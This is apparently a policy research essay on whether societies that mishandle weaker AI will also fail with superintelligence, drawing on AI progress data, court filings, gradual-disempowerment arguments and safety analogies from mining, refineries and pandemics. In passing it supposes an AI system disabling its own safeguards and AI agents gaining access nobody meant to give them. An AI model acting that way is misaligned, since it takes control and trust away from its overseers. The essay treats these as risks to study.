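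The best argument on Hammond's side is that faster AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. According to *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, most skills take practice, and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. For most skills that data doesn't exist, and automated researchers can't easily simulate a task they don't yet understand. To outdo the best diplomats, an AI would have to spend time negotiating, and the best way to get that experience would be for people across the economy to use it. Superintelligence would then come after wide use, much as Hammond assumes.

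This argument seems persuasive for diplomacy but much less so for mathematics or hacking, where a computer can check an answer on its own. It would also fail if AI could learn new skills from very few examples, as people often do. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that this wouldn't help, because most of the relevant data doesn't exist.

### What had arrived by late 2026

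The order of capabilities so far fits this argument about practice. AI has advanced furthest in mathematics, programming and computer security. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) mentions an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, and an AI's translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI has also found nearly a thousand security holes of one kind in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them.

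The evaluation organisation METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, and that the updated plot, which adds much longer tasks, showed some abilities still improving exponentially. If horizons double every four months, an hour in March 2025 becomes about 32 hours by November 2026 and about 2,000 hours, a year of full-time work, by late 2028.

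Most of METR's tasks involve software, though, and progress looks much worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, which may not extend to work that is harder to check.

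AI's economic effects are far smaller than its mathematical abilities might suggest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small because most of the investment is spent on imports. Including the stock market boom, the estimated increase in GDP is about 0.6%, and unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower.

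Those figures cover only the extra spending that AI has caused, not the gains in worker productivity that Hammond's argument is about. Furman thinks a small productivity gain is starting to appear, but describes the signs as "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026). They found that adoption was growing rapidly, but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, and the models have improved a good deal since then.

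An upheaval that GDP figures miss would most likely show up in employment. In *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cited the writer Derek Thompson's observation that American unemployment was below 5%, and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

Carollo and colleagues judged AI's effects on the labour market to be small and somewhat mixed. Hiring of beginners could fall even while unemployment stays low, and that fall would probably be the first sign if AI were doing junior work. But the effects don't yet look like the upheaval Hammond describes.

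Cost may explain part of the lag between what AI can do and what it has changed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of an AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a laboratory $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in five years. Prices have recently fallen faster, by a factor of five to ten a year on one estimate, which would shorten the wait to three or four years. So even if the best models stopped improving, cheap mental work could still cause a large upheaval. But AI companies can use the best models years before most firms can afford to use them in bulk, which is another reason to doubt that the economy will change first.

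AI research already seems to be speeding up. METR examined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with unusual access to internal information. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without humans, less than a year away.

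One uncertain number is weak support for that extrapolation, particularly when models still can't design a test that METR's staff find useful. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

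### The dispute over slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, would not be surprised by a small economic effect. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow. Companies have to turn a new capability into a product, users have to learn it, and then organisations and laws have to change, which is often the slowest step. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks are obvious. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

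They also complain that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that is little evidence of whether they use it, or what for. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

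The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that they look at the most cautious users when the most aggressive ones determine the pace. A hospital may spend years approving a tool that predicts sepsis while its doctors quietly ask a chatbot about their patients. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

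Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures count trivial uses together with serious ones. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but often to transcribe notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently counted different things, and both are too old to settle anything about 2026. The recent GDP and productivity figures are better evidence, and they support Narayanan and Kapoor.

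The AI Futures Project has a better point about which users matter. Its scenario depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled users who face little regulation, and they already use their latest models in their own research. Hospitals' reluctance to buy AI software would not delay an intelligence explosion inside one of these companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because AI can't overcome obstacles in the outside world by redesigning itself. This argument resembles the one about practice and has similar strengths and weaknesses. In a footnote they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

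They also warn against looking for a middle ground, since mixing the two worldviews could produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". But change can consistently be slow in hospitals and fast in AI laboratories. That combination is the silent path, where Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the economy and the AI Futures Project about the laboratories. It's the worst path for Hammond's premise because superintelligence would arrive before the upheaval.

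Even so, Hammond's concern about institutions could still be right. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal can use an AI that finds security holes the day he gets it, while the bank he targets has to wait for its next budget to respond. Weaker AI could therefore put institutions under heavy strain without visibly changing GDP, and AI's cyber skill is already testing their preparation. This supports a more modest version of the premise, in which harm from weaker AI comes before superintelligence but economic transformation may not.

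### The path so far

The evidence up to late 2026 looks most like the early part of the silent path. AI is improving fastest at the skills needed for AI research, AI research has apparently sped up, and the wider economy has changed little. Forethought's reply to people who plan only for this path therefore looks somewhat weaker now. It was right that AI was becoming capable enough to change a great deal, but a year later most of the economic change has yet to appear.

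The premise looks plainly false under the definition Hammond adopted in 2026, which already counts today's leading models as superintelligent. It remains open under the stricter definition, because no intelligence explosion has happened and models that lack judgment may need years of practice in ordinary jobs before they outdo the best humans at nearly everything.

Investors, voters and governments talk about AI constantly, so the path is "silent" only in its economic effects. There are also signs of the epistemic path, such as doctors and lawyers consulting chatbots. But Forethought's hopes for that path depend on tools that improve people's judgment, and current models are weakest at judgment.

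Several years of unusually fast productivity growth, with firms reorganising their work around AI agents, would be good evidence for the turbocharged economy. So would a large loss of white-collar jobs, concentrated in the occupations where employers use AI most. The case for the silent path would be much stronger if METR's staff began to find AI-designed tests useful while most firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

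## How could mishandling weaker AI leave society less able to handle superintelligence?

Early failure can cause later failure only if it damages something that people will need later. If a company were about to build a dangerous superintelligence, someone outside the company would have to find out, convince others that the danger was real, and have the power to stop the project. Society would also need to be able to recover if an early version caused an accident. Researchers have proposed several routes by which mishandling weaker AI could damage these abilities. The early steps of most routes are plausible, and a few have good evidence. The last step, from damaged institutions to failure with superintelligence, is almost always conjecture.

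### Cheaper monitoring and weaker governments

Hammond's argument starts with transaction costs, the costs of finding people to deal with, bargaining with them and checking that they do what they promised. The economist Ronald Coase used these costs to explain why companies exist. A carmaker could hire a separate contractor for every task, but contractors are hard to monitor and may deliver late, so employing and supervising people is often cheaper. Hammond explains governments in the same way in the second part of *AI and Leviathan*. A factory's neighbours could in principle bargain with its owner over every tonne of smoke, but a government can deal with the pollution more cheaply by taxing it.

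If this is right, a technology that changes transaction costs should change governments, and some historical evidence suggests that it does. Hammond cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the United States from 1817 to 1905 and found that the federal bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraphs made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. AI could make monitoring far cheaper still, because software can watch thousands of cameras at once.

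Hammond expects private actors in liberal democracies to gain more from this than governments, because they adopt AI faster and face fewer legal limits. Suppose software could reliably detect lies from a video of someone's face. American police couldn't force a suspect to take the test, because the Constitution protects people against self-incrimination. But an employer could secretly run it on a recorded job interview, and the law against doing so would be very hard to enforce.

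In the third part of the series, also from the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond uses ride-hailing apps as a small example of power moving from governments to companies. In markets like New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and the apps' ratings took over much of the job of keeping drivers honest. But New York's taxi commission still licenses the apps' drivers and sets their minimum pay, so a regulator can keep its authority even after its old methods are replaced.

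Hammond warns that AI could push a country out of what the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the "narrow corridor". They argue that freedom survives only where the state is strong enough to protect people and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Too weak a state leads to disorder, and too strong a state leads to despotism.

Hammond describes how a state could become too weak to control superintelligence. In this scenario, regulators lose track of a fast-growing economy. Tax revenue falls as income shifts from wages to capital, and companies take over public services. The government has rules for the most powerful AI models in the 2030s, but the rules break down once enormous computing power is common. Around 2045, engineers in a privately run city finish training a superintelligence, and nobody has the authority to stop them from switching it on.

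A state could also react by becoming too strong. In *The Narrow Path*, an interview from the Center for Humane Technology, Hammond recalls that protesters in the Arab Spring used social media to organise against weak governments, and that China responded by tightening its control over information. A government with pervasive control could probably stop a private superintelligence project. But nobody could stop the government's own project, and officials might be afraid to report that it was going wrong.

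Bullock and colleagues give a fuller version of the argument, focusing on AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across most mental work. One of their main concepts is legibility, or how much of society a government can see and measure. AI makes people more legible to the state, but it also helps them hide behind false identities and complicated financial structures. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could hide a good deal just because there are so many of them.

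Cheap AI monitoring can also change what a law means in practice. Human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, and the police usually let them. Tesla's self-driving software did the same until American regulators had Tesla recall it in 2022. Bullock and colleagues fear that if AI made every small offence visible, governments could enforce rules that people tolerate only because officials often ignore them.

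Governments could break this chain by using AI too, and Bullock and colleagues describe many ways it could make them stronger. For example, it could help tax authorities audit the complicated returns of the rich, which are too difficult for today's automated systems. But good software isn't enough. In a field study they cite, a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the tax department was still slow and inconsistent in acting because it had no clear process for doing so. AI will probably strengthen governments that can already reorganise themselves, and do much less for the ones Hammond worries about.

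### Courts and AI-written lawsuits

Courts are the best place to test this route because they keep detailed records. Hammond predicted that AI-assisted lawsuits would overwhelm American courts in 2032–35, but the increase began much sooner. For about two decades, people representing themselves brought roughly 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share had reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found a very similar rise.

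AI is probably the main cause. The increase is concentrated in cases where the plaintiff mostly needs to write a clear account of what happened, such as consumer credit disputes, and is almost absent from patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, some of them written by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019–2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. They don't claim to have proved causation, because everyone gained access to the chatbots at the same time, which left no comparison group.

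The courts' workload has grown even faster than the number of cases. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. A docket entry records a motion, response, order or similar event. Entries per case had risen by 38%, so the number of cases must have risen by almost 90%. TechSpot describes one man who sent 50 additional filings with his complaint. The court had to read and record them all before dismissing the case, and the judge ordered that any more would be "shredded without any additional notice".

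Only Congress can create more federal judgeships. According to Shah and Levy, interim guidance from 2024 also prohibits federal judges from using AI to draft opinions, while the people suing can use it as much as they like. This is the kind of unequal adoption that Hammond predicted.

So far, though, the courts have coped. Self-represented cases take about as long to resolve as they did before the pandemic, and judges dismiss 63% of those that end within 180 days, compared with 60% before AI. Judges may be giving each filing less attention, which these figures don't measure. State and local courts, which handle more than 90% of American cases, may also be under more strain. But there is no evidence yet that overwhelmed courts are pushing disputes into private arbitration, which is Hammond's next step.

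The increase in lawsuits also has benefits. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes Amr Abouelmagd, who had no lawyer, used ChatGPT to help write his motions in an international custody case, and won an order from a Supreme Court justice. Keeping people like him out would reduce the courts' workload without improving the court system.

The connection to superintelligence is even less certain. Suppose a government orders an AI company to stop training a dangerous model, and the company sues. Judges routinely hear urgent cases first, so a backlog of credit disputes needn't delay this one, even if an overloaded court might otherwise take months to decide. The backlog would matter if politicians had already responded to it by stripping courts of their powers, or if it had led the public to ignore the courts, but neither has happened because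 of AI.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Giving AI to an overloaded agency may solve its immediate problem but make the government less dependent on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, officials, police and soldiers, and the police and soldiers might refuse to attack a crowd. Companies need workers and customers. If AI could do all the work, produce most of the tax revenue and police the streets, governments and companies would have much less reason to care what people wanted.

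This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company that kept human managers would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that kept human officials and soldiers might fall behind its enemies. Attempts to help could also make things worse. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

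Kulveit and colleagues regard this loss of influence as a catastrophe in itself. It could also make superintelligence more dangerous, because the public would have little power to insist on caution. People might still vote and march against a reckless project, but a general strike would achieve little if AI did the work.

A failure to adapt to weaker AI could well be what starts to weaken society. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after the technology had spread, from managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

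The best evidence for this route comes from states funded by oil revenue rather than taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such governments are more independent of their citizens. This supports the idea that governments listen to people because they need them, but it doesn't show how soon AI could make people unnecessary. AI has had little effect on employment so far, and American workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. If superintelligence arrived within a few years, this process would barely have begun.

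Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who lose jobs or influence tend to organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. AI also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers. Countries will respond differently, so the loss of influence may not be global.

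Jedlička is right that the public probably won't accept all this passively, but resistance may not succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and a strike gives workers power only while their employer still needs them. People may also wait too long to resist because they expect the damage to fall on someone else. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28% thought it would affect their own job.

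Some early disruption could therefore be useful. If AI caused visible job losses while most people still had work, voters could demand protection and have the power to get it. Much larger losses might make voters angrier but leave them with less influence. They could also cause a bitter conflict between people who live off the AI industry and people it has made poorer, which Jedlička considers plausible. During such a conflict, a government might pass strict AI laws or be unable to pass anything.

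People could also lose the skills needed to judge superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues expect students and employers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before it does. Eventually, too few people might be able to tell whether an AI's work was sound. This is probably easier to prevent than the loss of political influence, because a government could pay a few thousand people to keep learning those skills.

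### Harms that accumulate

Institutions could become fragile by facing too many problems at once, even if they keep their purpose. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an event it would once have survived causes a collapse.

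Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. This world could collapse without any superintelligence, but a superintelligence could also trigger the collapse. An accident that a healthy society could contain might be fatal if the power grid was already failing and nobody trusted official instructions.

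Accumulation alone isn't enough to cause a collapse, because people repair damage. Let D be the damage that remains unrepaired, h the new harm each year, and r the fraction of existing damage that people repair each year. Then

dD/dt = h − rD

and the damage levels off at h/r. With invented numbers, if new harm is 6 points a year and people repair 30% of the damage a year, it levels off at 20 points. If the repair rate falls to 10%, it levels off at 60 points. Damage grows without limit only if new harm keeps increasing faster than people get better at repair, or if the damage itself keeps slowing the repairs. The second possibility is the more worrying. A cyberattack on hospitals is much harder to fix if the people who would fix it are already busy restoring the power grid.

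There is good evidence that failures can spread in this way through certain networks. Kasirzadeh mentions power stations whose failure overloads others, and small trading errors that set off chains of automated trades. Whether a whole society has a similar breaking point is much less certain, because people can adapt in ways a power grid can't, such as sharing generators, using cash and ignoring a broken computer system. Nobody has measured how quickly society repairs harms from AI in general. American courts are one of the few places with relevant data, and they were resolving cases at the usual speed even though the number brought by people without lawyers had almost doubled.

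### Warnings that nobody believes

If mishandling weaker AI damages shared knowledge, society could lose the ability to agree on what is happening quickly enough to respond, even if everything else still works. Suppose an engineer leaks a video of an AI system disabling its own safeguards. If convincing fakes are common, the company can say the video is fake, and many people will have no good way to tell whether it is. Politicians who would rather not act will then have an excuse.

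Kasirzadeh expects AI to undermine public evidence, such as documents and recordings, and private evidence, such as a message from a friend. Kulveit and colleagues add that societies have usually developed resistance to harmful ideas slowly, through experience. AI could produce and refine such ideas faster than people learn to recognise them.

People who sort good material from bad have already had trouble keeping up with AI-written text. Shah and Levy recall that in February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received five times its usual number of submissions, many of them written by AI, and temporarily stopped accepting stories. A safety regulator couldn't stop reading reports of danger, even if it received thousands of plausible ones written by AI.

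On the other hand, Shah and Levy's detector produced almost no false alarms, so it is still possible to recognise AI text. This is only moderately reassuring, because most litigants had no strong reason to disguise their use of AI, whereas propagandists would have one. Bullock and colleagues point to Community Notes on the social network X as a defence that works on a large scale. Users attach corrections to misleading posts, and the system favours those that people with different political views find helpful.

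Some disagreement about AI also has causes other than AI. Jedlička notes that leading researchers already range from very optimistic to very pessimistic, and that financial interests distort the debate. Perfect protection against fakes wouldn't settle that dispute. The public also doesn't have to judge every warning. If government inspectors could examine the AI system themselves, a fake video, or a real one that people took for fake, would matter much less.

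### Companies that governments can't refuse

Inspectors are useful only if their government is willing to overrule the company they inspect. Carvalho describes how a government could lose the power to do this. Advanced AI is very expensive to develop, so only a few companies can afford it. Governments want economic growth and fear falling behind rival countries, so they exempt these companies from ordinary rules. The companies expand into energy and transport, and become important to national security. Eventually one of them could punish a country by withdrawing its AI, which would be like a national strike. The government would then find it very hard to forbid that company to build superintelligence.

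Companies have turned money into political influence before. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades shaping government policy and public attitudes. The later steps are more speculative, and Carvalho presents the whole scenario as an unlikely but extreme possibility. The scenario depends on competitors being unable to catch up cheaply, because no single company can threaten to withdraw something that customers could buy elsewhere. Governments can also enforce competition law, and they have physical power over companies within their borders. For example, Henry Ford's factories switched from making cars to bombers during the Second World War.

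Concentration might even help, because three companies are easier to supervise than three thousand. A few good engineers and officials might also be enough to make superintelligence safe, which is a serious objection to all of these routes. If the outcome depends on a few laboratories and one competent agency, crowded courts and widespread distrust may hardly matter. Some countries have kept effective central banks while much of the rest of their government worked badly.

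Such an agency would still need money from the legislature, trained staff, and courts that would enforce its orders. It would also need to be independent of the companies it supervised, and Hammond's scenario seems most relevant here. In that scenario, by the late 2030s the American government can no longer carry out large technical projects itself and pays companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft to do them. An agency would struggle to shut down an AI company that rented it computers, supplied the models it used to check safety, and had previously employed most of its experts. If the agency had its own computers, its own experts and a secure budget, it could shut the company down even if the government had mishandled weaker AI in many ways.

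## Does handling small dangers badly predict handling large ones badly?

Whether mishandling weaker AI predicts mishandling superintelligence depends on why the two failures would occur together. A government that mishandled weaker AI might still have one agency good enough to deal with superintelligence, but few people would expect this, because it is natural to assume that whoever fails at an easy task will also fail at a hard one.

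An early failure would make a later one more likely if both had a common cause, such as a government's slow procedures and shortage of engineers. It would also do so if it caused lasting damage, for instance by leaving people unwilling to believe official warnings. But people could also learn from the early failure, which would make a later one less likely. For example, a cyberattack on hospitals could lead the government to hire the engineers it lacked.

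### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a country's institutions are equally likely to be weak or competent. Weak institutions adapt badly to weaker AI 80% of the time and fail with superintelligence 50% of the time. For competent institutions, the figures are 40% and 10%. Suppose for now that the early failure doesn't itself affect the later outcome, so the quality of the institutions is the only link between the two.

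Before anything happens, the chance of later failure is 30%, the average of 50% and 10%. Then the country bungles the adaptation. Weak institutions do this twice as often as competent ones, so the odds that the institutions are weak rise from 1:1 to 2:1. With E for early failure and L for later failure, as before,

P(L | E) = 2/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 10% ≈ 37%

Early failure would raise the chance of later failure only slightly, from 30% to 37%. Early success would be more informative, lowering the chance to 20%, because weak institutions rarely succeed early.

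The same numbers look far more dramatic in hindsight. A historian who studied only the later failures would find that about 73% of them followed an early failure to adapt, much as Hammond's sentence predicts, even though the early failures caused none of them. The share is this high partly because early failure is common, occurring in 60% of all cases.

If people learn enough from an early failure to cut the later risk by a quarter, the chance of later failure after an early one drops from 37% to 27.5%. That is below the 30% the country started with, so the early failure has made the country safer. It is still a bad sign, because countries that handled weaker AI well have only a 20% chance of failing later. Learning would have to cut the risk by more than about 45% for an early failure to predict a lower later risk than an early success does.

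| Effect of an early failure | Chance of later failure after an early failure | Chance of later failure after an early success | Share of later failures that follow an early one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 20% | 73% |
| Damage raises the later risk by a quarter | 46% | 20% | 77% |
| Learning cuts the later risk by a quarter | 27.5% | 20% | 67% |
| Learning cuts the later risk by half | 18% | 20% | 58% |

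In every row, most later failures follow an early one, so a list of disasters that began with smaller failures can't show whether the smaller failures did damage or taught people something. Comparing institutions of similar quality is more useful. If early and later failures are linked only by a common cause, weak institutions will fail later half the time whether or not they failed early. Someone who already knows that an institution is weak then learns nothing more about its chance of failing later from its early failure.

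A longer record is also much stronger evidence than a single episode. The chance of later failure rises to 46% if the country bungles three separate early problems, and falls to 11% if it handles all three well.

### Accidents at work

Safety researchers have argued about a version of this question since the 1930s, when Herbert Heinrich studied about 50,000 workplace incidents. He concluded that for each major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury, a ratio that forms a triangle with the major injury at the top. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* describes a later version with four layers: 600 unsafe acts, 30 near misses, 10 minor injuries and one major injury. Many companies inferred that they could prevent deaths by reducing small accidents. Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because the original data are no longer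 available.

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) tested whether incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next year, using records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. At first, every kind of incident appeared to predict a death. Each permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds by 6.6, and each injury that made someone miss work raised them by 10%.

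Much of this was due to the size of the mines. A mine with 2,000 workers will have more sprained backs and more deaths than a mine with 20, even if it is no more dangerous to work in. When Yorio and Moore controlled for hours worked and for the other kinds of incident, a disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by only 1.37, and the number of ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths.

Incidents that injured nobody still predicted deaths, although each one raised the odds by only about 2%. The incidents that American mines have to report even when nobody is hurt include roof falls, gas explosions, failures of hoisting equipment, and fires that burn for more than half an hour. A roof fall that misses everyone has the same causes as one that kills three people, and the difference is mostly luck. By contrast, few accidents that sprain someone's back could have killed them.

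Ordinary injuries did help predict deaths when a mine had lost many days of work to them. Mines that lost more than 100 days of normal work to injuries in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death in the next year, compared with mines that lost none, after allowing for hours worked. But mines that lost 16 days or fewer were no more likely to have a death than mines that lost none.

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) found no discernible association between changes in the recordable injury rate and deaths in 15 years of monthly data from ten construction companies. This rate is roughly the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours of work, about what 100 full-time employees do in a year. Deaths are rare enough that a sample of ten companies could miss a modest link, so this result is weaker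 evidence than the study of mines.

Hallowell and colleagues also showed that a short record is weak evidence of a company's true injury rate. Between 96% and 98% of the variation in the rate was random. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours of work could have a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 5.7 injuries over the same number of hours. Past rates weren't much use for predicting future ones without at least 100 months of data. Two or three failures with AI provide far less evidence than that for judging a government.

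In the Canadian province of Alberta, the rate of lost-time injury claims fell by 37.3% from 2006 to 2010, while workplace deaths rose from 124 to 136, The Safety Mag reports. The 12 extra deaths could easily be chance, but if deaths had fallen at the same rate as injury claims, there would have been about 78 in 2010, assuming a workforce of the same size. Most of the injuries were sprains and strains from over-exertion, whereas people die in falls from a height or when heavy equipment hits them.

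### The refinery with improving injury rates

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigated and urged BP to set up an independent review of its American refineries. BP appointed the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker.

The panel found that BP had greatly reduced its rate of personal injuries before the explosion. According to the journalist Izundu, writing in an oil industry magazine, the panel concluded that BP had mistaken this improvement for evidence that its process safety was acceptable. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous chemicals. The panel found "material deficiencies" in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries.

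The two kinds of safety need different work. Handrails and safety glasses prevent falls and eye injuries, but they don't stop a tank from overflowing. A falling injury rate can also draw attention away from the larger danger. Hallowell and colleagues note that companies use the rate to evaluate managers and choose contractors, so managers have much more reason to work on common injuries than to spend money preventing an explosion that will probably never happen while they hold the job.

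BP is a single company, and people study it because it had a disaster. Nobody has counted the refineries where injury rates improved and nothing exploded, so the case can't show how often a good record on small dangers is misleading, only how it can mislead. An AI company could make the same mistake if its chatbot almost never insulted anybody and its managers concluded from this that they had good control over an AI agent with access to the company's servers. The Chemical Safety Board wanted BP to adopt new indicators of safety. For the AI company, a better indicator might be how often agents obtained access nobody meant to give them.

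### Did preparedness scores predict COVID-19 deaths?

Pandemics let us compare whole countries. In October 2019, just before COVID-19 appeared, two American organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain came second. The index measures countries' capacities rather than how they handled earlier outbreaks, so it can be used to test the common cause, meaning whether countries that look strong in advance do better in a large emergency.

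The first studies found that countries with better preparedness scores tended to do worse. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 rich countries by their cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to mid-May 2020. The United States came 32nd, Britain 35th and the Netherlands, third on the index, last. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, which looked at deaths up to July 2020, found a weak correlation of 0.31 between better scores and more deaths.

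Abbey and colleagues' ranking has obvious faults. Their data put New Zealand's recovery rate at 124%, which is impossible, and Britain's at less than 1%, probably because Britain hardly recorded recoveries. Dropping the recovery measure would not have made the index look accurate, though, because the United States and Britain also ranked near the bottom on deaths.

A more serious problem is that well-prepared countries record more of their deaths. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues estimated that official figures included about 39% of COVID-19 deaths worldwide up to the end of 2021, with 75% included in high-income countries and only 9% in sub-Saharan Africa (*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, 2024). Rich countries also have older populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed old people. Markovic, Salom and colleagues attributed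 most of the apparent link between preparedness and worse outcomes to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks (*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, 2022).

In Europe, the relationship between preparedness and pandemic death rates reversed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the larger countries of the European Union and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher index scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates (−0.55).

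Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, dealt with both under-reporting and age in 183 countries. They used excess deaths, the number of deaths above what would be normal, which include COVID-19 deaths that nobody diagnosed. Then they divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

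ratio = excess deaths / Σ (American death rate at age i × population at age i)

A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as American death rates would produce. The correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before the adjustment for age, too small to distinguish from chance, and −0.39 after it, meaning that countries rated better prepared tended to have fewer excess deaths. The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

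A correlation of −0.39 leaves about 85% of the variation between countries unexplained. The United States had the highest score in the world but only the 41st lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries. A country with enough laboratories and experts can still have a fragmented response, which Ledesma and colleagues blame for the US result. They cite states following different strategies, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public.

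The result also depends on the source of the excess-death estimates, and it disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced their main source with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index. The team published the unfavourable results alongside the favourable ones, but it would be unwise to treat −0.39 as settled.

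A higher score on the part of the index that covers a country's general condition, including its politics, infrastructure and social resilience, still predicted fewer deaths with all three sets of estimates. The best single predictor in the main analysis was government effectiveness, with a correlation of −0.60. The quality of laboratory systems had a correlation of only −0.14, and practising emergency plans was about as weak a predictor. This is what one would expect if general competence helped countries handle many kinds of emergencies.

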